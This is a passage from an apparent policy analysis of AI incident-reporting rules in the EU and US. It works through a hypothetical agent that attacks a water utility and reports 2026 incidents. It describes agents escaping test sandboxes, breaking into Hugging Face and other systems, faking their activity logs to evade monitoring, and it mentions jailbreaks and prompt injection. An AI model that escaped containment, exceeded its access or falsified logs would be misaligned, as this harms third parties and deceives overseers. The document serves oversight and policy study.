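Article 55 binds every developer of a model with systemic risk, whether or not it has signed the Code. Signing gives the developer a recognised way to show that it complies. A company that has not signed can use other methods, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), but it must persuade the AI Office that they are good enough.

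A signatory that reports a cyberattack on the eighth day, three days later than it promised, has broken a commitment in the Code. It has not automatically broken the Act, but it would have to explain why its report was still "without undue delay". The Commission must also take a developer's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is an amending law in force since 27 July 2026. Its preamble confirms that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity, which means the Commission does not have to assume that a company following the Code obeys the law. The omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by an implementing act. Such approval could have given a code general validity across the EU. The two-day and five-day deadlines are therefore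 likely to remain promises by the companies that signed, unless lawmakers write them into the Act.

### Evaluation results at release

Signatories also promise to send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report for each new model by the time they place it on the market. This is probably the most important difference between the European and American systems, because in Europe a release, rather than an accident, triggers the report, so the AI Office receives evaluation results even if the model has never hurt anyone.

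In a Model Report, the developer must justify its decision that the model's systemic risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would fail. It must include all evaluation results relevant to those risks, explain how it ran and scored the tests, and provide at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more examples. The developer must also supply available reports from outside evaluators, as far as existing confidentiality duties allow, and describe how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. By comparison, the summaries of internal risk that large developers send to California and New York need not include any underlying results.

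Suppose the developer in the water utility example had released its model in the EU on 4 May. Its Model Report would have had to describe the March break-in on the practice system and the April safeguard failure. The AI Office would have known about both almost a month before the attack. The details might have come later, because the AI Office can let a developer acting in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days late. The developer must still send an interim version without delay, but it need only give the reasons for proceeding and any material changes in the wider risks.

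The episode later in May, when an engineer stopped the agent before it entered a real utility, would be a near miss under the Code, because a serious incident could have happened but did not. A near miss does not require its own incident report, but it can require the developer to update the Model Report if it materially undermines the case that the risks are acceptable. The developer has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish the update and must give the AI Office access within five business days of approving it, so the office might well have learned of the episode only after the attack on 1 June. Developers must otherwise update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

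Model Reports have limits as an early warning. The AI Office does not have to approve a report before the model is released. The Code also does not require anyone to pass the findings to the people at risk, so a water utility exposed to the risk might not learn of them. Signatories publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can leave out details whose publication would weaken safeguards or reveal commercial secrets.

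A developer that has not signed the Code does not have to submit a Model Report unprompted. The Act does require it to keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, and to provide it if the AI Office asks. If the developer had not signed, the AI Office would have received the March finding only by asking for it.

### Developers outside the EU

The Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Placing a model on the market means supplying it there for the first time in the course of business, even free of charge. The Act therefore covers a Californian developer that sells a French bank access to its model, and a Chinese company that offers its model's weights to European businesses. An open licence reduces the paperwork for ordinary models, but Arab 48 notes that it does not do so for models with systemic risk.

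A developer outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before entering the market there. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) includes this requirement in its chart of duties. The representative keeps the model's documentation and answers the AI Office's questions. If the representative believes that the developer paying it is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why.

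Article 55 does not require the harm to occur in Europe. If the attacked utility were in Ohio, a California developer that had placed the model on the EU market would apparently still have to report to the AI Office.

It is less certain whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. A model counts as placed on the market if its developer builds it into a product and sells that product in the EU. The Act's preamble exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. But the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that this exemption does not apply to systemic-risk models. However, IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping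 before they reach the market.

This matters because the most worrying incidents may happen during testing. Under Recital 115, part of the Act's preamble, a developer should report if the "development or use" of its model causes a serious incident (European Commission, *Recital 115*). The Code likewise covers the model's whole life, including the period before release. These passages favour reporting, but a preamble cannot override the definition in the Act itself. A developer that caused an accident while testing a model and then abandoned the model could reasonably argue that the Act never applied. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, which OpenAI did report to the AI Office, was reportable, but that future incidents may not be.

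A foreign developer may also be subject to secrecy laws at home. The Code allows it to redact the Model Report it sends to the AI Office only where national security laws that bind it require this. For incident reports, the Code mentions only redactions that other EU law requires. A US developer whose government had forbidden it to disclose how an attack worked could therefore redact those details from a Model Report and still comply with the Code, but might break the Code by leaving them out of an incident report.

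### High-risk systems and exploited software flaws

Two other European duties can apply to AI companies, with different triggers and mostly different recipients. Article 73 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which are defined by their use rather than their computing power. They include systems that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in a water supply, but an agent that attacks a water supply is not high-risk for that reason alone.

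The provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it occurred. According to the law firm Freshfields, the general deadline is 15 days, with two days for the most urgent cases and ten for a death. Under the omnibus, a provider reports to the AI Office instead if it, or another company in its group, also developed the underlying model. This exception does not cover safety components in critical infrastructure, so those reports would still go to national authorities.

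The omnibus postponed the main rules on high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It did not postpone the reporting duty in Article 73, but that duty probably has little practical effect until December 2027 because the rules that classify systems as high-risk are postponed.

The omnibus did not delay the reporting duty in the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of hardware and software. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms that this duty began on 11 September 2026, more than a year before the law's main product rules. Manufacturers must report severe security incidents and "actively exploited" vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that, according to reliable evidence, a malicious actor has used without the system owner's permission. According to itcko's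 *Cyber Resilience Act*, manufacturers must send an early warning about a vulnerability within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Reports go at the same time to a national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*.

An AI developer must file these reports for software it sells in the EU, such as a desktop app that runs its agent. The duty would not cover the April finding, because the evaluator who got past the model's safeguards had permission and meant no harm. If the agent broke into the utility through a flaw in commercial control software, the duty would fall on the software's maker, though it is unclear whether an agent acting without instructions is a "malicious actor". According to Freshfields, severe incidents include those that allow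 malicious code to run on a customer's system, so the maker might have to report anyway.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office can now demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model if the documents are insufficient, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million, compared with $3 million for a repeated violation in New York. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, quoted in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year. He considers an order to stop using a system the bigger risk for companies.

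The AI Office used its powers within a month to send its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models, and another, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data.

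The Commission has begun to receive incident reports. In September 2026 it confirmed that it had received one from OpenAI about agents that used a German wiki as a noticeboard, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). Edits to a wiki do not obviously amount to any of the four harms in the Act, so OpenAI may have read its duty broadly or reported as a precaution. Other developers may not do the same.

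The AI Office can also learn what a developer leaves out of its reports. Its whistleblower tool accepts anonymous reports from people with a professional connection to a developer, including contractors, whom California's SB 53 does not protect. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain to the Commission if they suspect that the model's developer has broken the rules. However, being able to report does not guarantee legal protection, and the chairs of the Code's safety chapter warned in 2025 that existing whistleblower protections were limited.

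### Sharing reports with other governments

Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission and everyone else who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential information. The Code confirms that this protection covers what signatories send to the AI Office. The AI Office can still share information with national authorities in the EU and, under some conditions, with governments outside it.

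Article 78, as reproduced by the data protection firm DATUREX, allows the Commission and EU countries to exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries". The exchange must be necessary and consistent with international and trade agreements, and the foreign authority must be covered by a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection. The article does not require the Commission to share information, or to ask the developer's permission before doing so.

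The word "regulatory" may exclude some of the bodies best able to understand a report. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, tests advanced models but has no regulation to enforce, as the Code's chairs observed. An intelligence agency would be even less likely to qualify. The AI Office could perhaps send a confidential report to a foreign regulator, which could then consult its own experts if the arrangement between them allowed this.

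Article 78 also leaves the Commission free to issue warnings across borders. If the AI Office learned that an agent could break into a common type of water control system, it could probably warn a Canadian authority without handing over the developer's logs. The developer could also tell Canada directly, since the AI Act does not prevent a company from giving its own findings to another government, although its home country's export laws might.

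## The US federal government: compulsory reports in 2023, voluntary ones in 2026

The federal government has only once required AI developers in general to report the results of their safety tests. President Joe Biden imposed that duty through Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. During 2026, federal officials asked developers for more and more information, sometimes in language that sounded like a command, but by early December they had not restored a general duty.

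### The 2023 order and its legal basis

Executive Order 14110 covered companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security. It provisionally set the threshold at 10²⁶ training operations, the number California and New York later chose, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. These companies had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do something harmful. Until NIST wrote guidance on such tests, companies had to report any results they had on certain dangers, including help with biological weapons, attacks on software flaws, and self-replication.

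In the water utility example, the March finding that an agent could break into a practice copy of a control system would have been one of these results. The June attack might not have required a report of its own, because the order did not mention incidents.

The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president direct industry for national defence. It is best known for orders that put military needs ahead of those of other customers. It also lets the government demand information from companies, a power the Commerce Department had long used to survey defence suppliers. Wilfully refusing to answer is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. The act also limits the publication of confidential business information.

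In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. A company that had trained a model above the threshold, or planned to within six months, would have to notify the bureau by the 15th of the month after each quarter. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. In the example, the developer's notice would have been due on 15 April. If the questions had arrived on 20 April, the bureau would have had the March result by 20 May, 12 days before the attack. The proposal also covered foreign nationals in the United States and foreign branches of American companies.

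Opponents, including Republicans in Congress, objected that lawmakers had written the act to secure military supplies, not to supervise a commercial technology. The act's power to demand information has to serve the act's purposes, and a test of whether a model can help build a weapon seems to concern danger more than supply. Commerce answered that the armed forces would depend on these models, so the government needed to know whether they were safe and secure. Both arguments are reasonable, and no court decided between them. The reports also raised a practical worry, because a file describing how every leading developer guards its weights would be very useful to a spy.

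Commerce had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. It also had not finished a rule, proposed in January 2024, to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models with possible uses in cyberattacks.

### June 2026: early access for government testers

Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, offers the government a different way to learn what a model can do. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, NSA and CISA 60 days to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The NSA director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it.

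The order does not bind developers. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) emphasises that they may provide access but need not, and the text cannot be read as authorising a compulsory licence or approval before release. An earlier draft had a 90-day window, according to Tom's Hardware. Export law is a separate power that is binding, and the government applied it to two Anthropic models in the same month.

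Unlike a report, access lets officials run their own tests, so they do not depend on what the developer chose to measure. If the developer in the example had planned to give its model to trusted partners on 4 May, the government could have had it from 4 April and might have found the March ability itself. But the benchmarks cover only cyber skills, so a model that was dangerous solely because it could help design a pathogen would not qualify. The window also depends on a planned release, so a developer that used a model internally for months would have no deadline prompting it to offer access.

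The order also set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, in which participation is again voluntary. If the agent had broken in through a flaw in commercial control software, the developer could have reported the flaw to the clearinghouse so that the software's maker could fix it. The fix would have protected the utility from this attack, but the government would not have learned from the report that the model could find other flaws.

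### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* describes a one-page document that promises "four layers of controls and audits", including internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by each company's board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding, and the commitments CBS News lists do not include reporting findings to the government.

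At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. They also want an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027 to assess compliance with the accord, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (2026), from the Czech news site iDNES.cz. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the accord has no penalty for missing these dates.

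The auditors could become an important source of findings, but it is not settled who will receive their reports. Scott Kupor, one of the officials in charge of AI policy, has suggested that auditors report to company boards while the government keeps the ability to verify compliance, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Under that arrangement, a board could read about the March finding and not disclose it. A company that ignored the accord while publicly claiming to follow it would take a bigger risk, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims.

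### The Super Intelligence Force and its demand for disclosure

On 4 October 2026, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering.

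Within a week, the Force told AI companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and to repair the harm. Axios reported the statement on 9 October, and accounts of it differ in tone. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays the Axios story, describes reporting as a national security duty rather than a voluntary step. A law firm's summary, Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), says more mildly that the Force "called on" companies to disclose. The Force's leaders also warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

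The milder account is closer to the legal position. A presidential task force cannot create a duty for private companies unless a statute gives it that power, and the Force has not cited one. UA.News notes that the report of the statement mentions no sanctions or way of monitoring compliance. Clayton seemed to treat the question as open on 17 October. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that he cited visa applications filed with the State Department by Anthropic's test agents as an example of why the Force was considering mandatory reports. The Force would have had no reason to consider them if the statement of 9 October had already made reports mandatory.

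The Force can still pressure companies through the agencies its members lead or work with. Kupor plans to rely on existing criminal and civil law, with help from the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission and the SEC. The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI safety* reports that legal experts doubt how well this will work, because legislators did not write product liability and anti-hacking laws with AI models in mind. The main federal hacking statute generally requires proof that someone broke into a computer knowingly or intentionally, which is hard to show when an AI agent did it without instructions. These laws also do not punish failure to report a break-in. Hiding a known federal felony can be a crime, but courts generally require an active step to conceal it, so silence alone would not be enough.

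The Justice Department formed its own AI task force under a memo of 13 October. The task force's work includes advising prosecutors on how to evaluate companies' compliance measures, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). If that guidance gave credit for prompt reports, developers would have a reason to report even without a legal duty to do so.

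Michael is responsible for building a reporting system for developers, which Stan describes as a source of early warnings about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other issues. A jailbreak is a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards, so the system could cover the April finding, which California's and New York's incident rules leave out. It is less clear whether the system would cover the March finding, which concerns an ability rather than a breach. The Force does not appear to have opened the system by early December.

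The Force had also not yet made its recommendations to the president, which are due 120 days after it began work. MeriTalk's account suggests that the period runs from Trump's announcement, which would make the deadline 1 February 2027. Stan reports that it runs from the first official meeting on 15 October, which would make the deadline 12 February. Those at the meeting commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers but did not discuss new laws or rules.

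### The Key Practices and the idea of a control incident

On 16 October NIST, NSA and CISA published the Key Practices, ten voluntary recommendations for organisations that train or test highly capable agents with little supervision. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) calls them the government's most detailed advice on securing sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test models. The NSA (2026) says the agencies "strongly encourage" everyone who uses such systems to adopt the practices.

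The central concept is the control incident, in which an agent takes a significant, uninstructed action that compromises a limit its operator set. The limit can be implicit. For example, an operator who tells an agent to attack a practice system does not also have to tell it to leave real systems alone. The agencies do not define "significant" and leave severity scores to future work. For now, each company should write its own criteria.

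The NSA's press release describes a control incident slightly differently, as one that has "real-world impacts" and goes beyond what the user intended. The guidance itself includes actions that affect nobody outside the company. A developer relying on the press release might therefore overlook an agent that switched off its own monitor in a sealed test, the kind of early sign the guidance seems designed to catch.

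The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which an AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or the information in it is the target. The June attack was both, because it came from the developer's agent and targeted the utility's control system. If hackers had stolen the model's weights, the developer would have suffered a cybersecurity incident but not a control incident. An agent that made an unauthorised payment from its operator's account, or moved a machine in a way nobody had allowed, could cause a control incident without a cybersecurity incident. The distinction fills a gap, because the SEC's rule and most other American laws on cyber incidents focus on the organisation that was attacked.

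"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any hostile party directed the agent to act. This excludes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads, and models in which someone has planted a backdoor. The agencies explain in a footnote that they do not treat the resulting actions as the primary cause of a control incident. National Law Review sums up the test as whether the agent itself departed from its mandate.

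There is good reason to classify prompt injections and control incidents separately, because they call for different investigations. After a prompt injection, investigators need to find the attacker and stop the agent from obeying strangers. A control incident has no attacker, and the fault probably lies in the agent's training, its instructions or the limits placed on it. An agency that collected both under one name would find it harder to tell whether agents were becoming less controllable.

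The exclusion makes less sense from the victim's side, because the town loses its water whether or not the agent was following planted instructions. Parnes (2026) argues in an opinion article, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The exclusion could also delay reports, because an agent may read thousands of pages before it acts, and a developer might need weeks to establish that none of them contained hidden instructions. Until then, the developer could reason that it did not know whether it had a control incident. Mixed cases are harder to classify, and the footnote does not address them. If a planted instruction sent the agent to look up a pump manual and the agent then attacked the pumps on its own initiative, the attack would presumably count as a control incident, since nobody had asked for it.

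### What the Key Practices ask developers to report

The last three practices cover communication with outsiders. A developer should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, even if the agent used those systems only to reach its final target. If the agent had reached the utility through a cloud company's server, the developer should have notified both the cloud company and the utility. National Law Review adds that developers should share timelines and transcripts with the people responding to the incident at the affected organisations. Under the Key Practices, developers should also set up a channel for outsiders to report problems. In the example, this could have helped the utility reach the developer before 20 June, if it had some sign that an AI agent was involved.

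The developer should first meet its legal reporting duties, such as any cyber report it owes to CISA, and then voluntarily share information about control incidents and near misses with NIST's AI centre and the NSA's AI security centre. These voluntary reports should explain what the agent did without permission and why, not only which system it got into. This makes them more useful than the short incident report California requires, which need not explain the technical cause. The final practice is to share details with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Neither summary mentions a fixed deadline for the voluntary reports.

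Other practices should make the reports more reliable. Developers should keep the model's weights, tamper-resistant logs and records of its reasoning, as far as an investigation needs them. People should verify the key facts, and developers should cross-check them with models from a different family, presumably because a closely related model might share the faults of the one under investigation. Before restarting the agent, the developer should confirm that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did.

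The guidance covers events rather than abilities. In March the agent attacked the system it had been told to attack, so there was no control incident and nothing to share under these practices. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update its main guide to incident response, possibly with a separate part on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, and to study what information organisations should share.

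### The cyber reporting rule for critical infrastructure

A compulsory federal rule is close to completion, but it covers cyberattacks in general. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require covered organisations to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. CISA missed the statutory deadline of October 2025 for its final rule and then a target of May 2026, according to Poireault's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026). MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that CISA also missed a September target, sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and was still awaiting the outcome on 11 November. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*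 gives early 2027 as the expected date for the rule to take effect.

Large AI developers will probably fall under it. The rule as proposed covers companies in 16 sectors, including information technology, unless they count as small businesses. Poireault quotes an estimate that it would cover about 316,000 organisations. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* notes that industry and Congress complained about the proposal's breadth, and that CISA may redefine who is covered.

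Even so, the rule would give the government only part of what it wants to know about AI, because a company must report only the incidents it experiences itself. If hackers copied a developer's weights, the developer would very likely have to report the theft within 72 hours, whereas California and New York wait until someone is hurt. If the developer's agent attacked someone else, the victim would have to report the attack. The hardest case is an agent that escapes its sandbox and steals passwords from its own developer's network. The developer's systems would then be in jeopardy, so the rule might apply even though the intruder was its own product.

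The table applies the federal measures to the four events in the water utility example.

| Event | 2023 order (revoked) | Key Practices | CIRCIA, as proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March: the agent breaks into a practice system | Compulsory report of a test result | Not covered | Not covered |
| April: an outside evaluator gets past the safeguards | Probably a compulsory report | Not covered | Not covered |
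| May: the agent probes a real utility and an engineer stops it | No clear duty | Voluntary report | Probably not covered, since it did not get in |
| June: the agent cuts off the town's water | No clear duty | Voluntary report | The utility reports, if the rule covers it; the developer probably does not |

CIRCIA also protects companies that report. Poireault explains that the public cannot obtain the reports under freedom of information law and that the government cannot use them as evidence in enforcement actions, unless the company waives these protections. The protections do not cover the underlying incident or answers that CISA obtains by subpoena. CISA can subpoena a company that fails to report and can refer it to the Justice Department.

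### How far the government can rely on voluntary reports

The strongest recent evidence for voluntary reporting comes from cryptography. On 2 December 2026 the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director's office confirmed that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that weaken some encryption now in use. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, the agencies and the companies assessed the discoveries together and found no immediate and widespread threat. Like the March finding, these discoveries concerned what models can do, and no general reporting duty covered them. Clayton's argument for "candid and comprehensive" dialogue depends on this kind of cooperation, which a company might restrict if its lawyers had to approve every sentence.

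Voluntary guidance is also much quicker to produce. The agencies published the Key Practices 12 days after Trump announced the Force, while CISA has spent more than four years on the CIRCIA rule. The agencies can revise a definition such as "control incident" as they learn how agents fail, and they can ask for reports of near misses without having to prove that each one warrants a legal duty to report it.

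Companies may be less open about their own failures than they were in the cryptography case, where the weakness was in other people's encryption and the discovery was evidence of how capable the companies' models were. A developer that reports an escaped agent admits that its own controls failed, and the worse the failure, the more it stands to lose by reporting it. Kupor seems to accept this, since he has said that the government will not simply wait for companies to vouch for themselves.

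The government previously relied on voluntary reporting of cyberattacks. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) attributes the move to a compulsory system to concerns raised after Russian hackers used SolarWinds software to enter federal agencies and ransomware led to the shutdown of the Colonial fuel pipeline in 2021. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) applies the same reasoning to AI, proposing that developers notify a government agency of incidents and that the agency then help them change their security and safety procedures.

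A voluntary system also probably does not always produce franker reports. National Law Review expects courts, insurers and business partners to use the Key Practices as a benchmark for reasonable conduct, even though they are voluntary. It notes that the practices do not address legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers out of court, and it advises companies to consider running investigations under a lawyer's direction. A developer that followed this advice would probably share less. CIRCIA combines its reporting duty with legal protection, so a company might well write a more candid report under CIRCIA than under the voluntary guidance. The Force could perhaps persuade federal agencies not to use reports against the developers who submit them, but only an act of Congress could keep the reports from private plaintiffs and state attorneys general.

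## The agent incidents of 2026: who was told, and when

According to Parnes, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases between July and October 2026 in which their AI agents took unauthorised actions during training or testing. Parnes thinks the real number is probably above 80, and finds that about half of the incidents reached someone outside the company. The five incidents in the table affected real organisations, and enough of their dates are public to test the reporting rules against them.

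| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | Notice to the affected party | Role of government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | Regulator (European Commission, California) |
| OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | Between late July and 10 September | 10 September | Victim |
| Anthropic model files practice visa applications on a live US site | May and August | By October | By October | Victim, and also the government asking developers for reports |
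| Anthropic model sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | About 28 September | Early October | Victim |
| Google's Gemini enters three companies' systems | May | Confirmed about four months later | No public date | No known role |

### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off some safeguards and was running the test in an environment meant to keep the models off the internet. The models, running as agents, escaped and searched for answers to the test. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the agents gained administrator-level access to some of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

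According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents, and on 20 July it found evidence connecting them to the attack. It told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

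OpenAI was quick, counting from 20 July. A 72-hour deadline would have run out on 23 July and a 15-day deadline on 4 August. But OpenAI owed much of its speed to Hugging Face, the victim, which had already investigated. OpenAI could therefore match stolen credentials in its own files with ones Hugging Face had replaced. If Hugging Face had noticed nothing, OpenAI might have needed much longer to work out where its agents had been.

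The answer also changes if "discovery" includes the earlier warning signs. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to the hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July, responders found that an internal server had been compromised at administrator level. OpenAI took the server offline, reported the flaw to the maker of the server's software on 6 July, and resumed the tests on 7 July. Four days later, its agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI accepts that some of these signals should have triggered an earlier response.

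No rule clearly required OpenAI to tell a government about any of these incidents, because nobody outside the company had yet come to harm. The internet access in May would probably have counted as a control incident under the Key Practices that US agencies published in October. A voluntary report at the end of May would have reached the agencies about six weeks before the breach. That report might not have prevented anything, because the agencies would have had to see that the incident mattered when OpenAI's own leaders had not.

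The leaders of the response on 5 July had a partial excuse, because they did not know about the message board that another team had seen in May. It can therefore be unclear whose knowledge starts the reporting period even between teams in one company, as it is with foreign subsidiaries. If discovery meant the moment when the facts reached someone able to recognise them, companies whose teams don't talk to each other would have longer to report.

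Outsiders can check little of this chronology, and the public account of what OpenAI knew, and when, comes mainly from OpenAI. The company let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, study the agents' behaviour, but Mission Local reports that they had access only to the period from 26 June to 13 July and agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed the problem.

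### Why California did not require a report

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody had died or been injured, and there was no sign of damage close to $1 billion, so three of the law's four categories did not apply.

Whether OpenAI had to report under the remaining category, deception, is less clear than the official answer suggests. This category requires no injury, and METR found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers tests designed to elicit deception, and this one was designed to measure hacking. If the agents falsified the logs to get around OpenAI's monitoring, and if this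 showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, OpenAI arguably owed California a report, though the law largely leaves it to the developer to judge whether the risk had increased that much.

A spokesperson for Cal OES told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That describes the law fairly, but the law leaves the state dependent on what companies choose to publish. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. OpenAI asked California in August to extend the law to conduct of this kind, according to TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

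The state can also get information by investigating. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the hack, and his inquiry could go much further than the short description SB 53 requires in an incident report. But the state can only investigate incidents it knows about, and it knew about this one because OpenAI had gone public.

### What OpenAI told the European Commission

The European Commission heard about the breach almost immediately. On 23 July its spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had notified it but gave no details, according to EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that Commission officials later said OpenAI had informed them before the incident became public, which puts the notice no later than 21 July.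 The Code of Practice's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches would have run until 25 July.

The natural legal basis for the notice is Article 55 of the AI Act, but lawyers disagree about whether it applied to a model under test. The Act exempts research and testing, but not tests in real-world conditions. According to MLex (2026), it is unclear how the exemption works when a model escapes a closed test and affects real systems. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the event probably falls outside the reporting rules, while Bastians and Herbosch take the opposite view.

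The case for a duty to report is much stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol than for the internal research model that drove most of the attack. OpenAI never meant to release the research model, but Sol was already on sale in Europe, as DIGITAL SME, a European association of small technology firms, points out. By OpenAI's own account, one Sol agent ran code on a Hugging Face server and another copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. OpenAI could still argue that the version of Sol it was testing was not the product it sold, because it ran without the usual safeguards.

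The Commission seems inclined to read the Act broadly. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, which relays a Euronews report, quotes an official who says the Act can apply if a model breaks out of a test and affects the EU market. It also reports that the Commission found the information the companies volunteered insufficient and demanded more. A regulator may therefore be notified on time and still lack the facts it needs.

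OpenAI may have taken a narrower view of its duty in other cases, and there are conflicting accounts of the German wiki incident. Thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's were active on the wiki from 11 May to 2 July. Four outside researchers discovered the activity, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. Two days later, Regnier acknowledged an incident report from OpenAI but would not say when it had arrived. EFE's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* and TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* both treat the report as being about the wiki.

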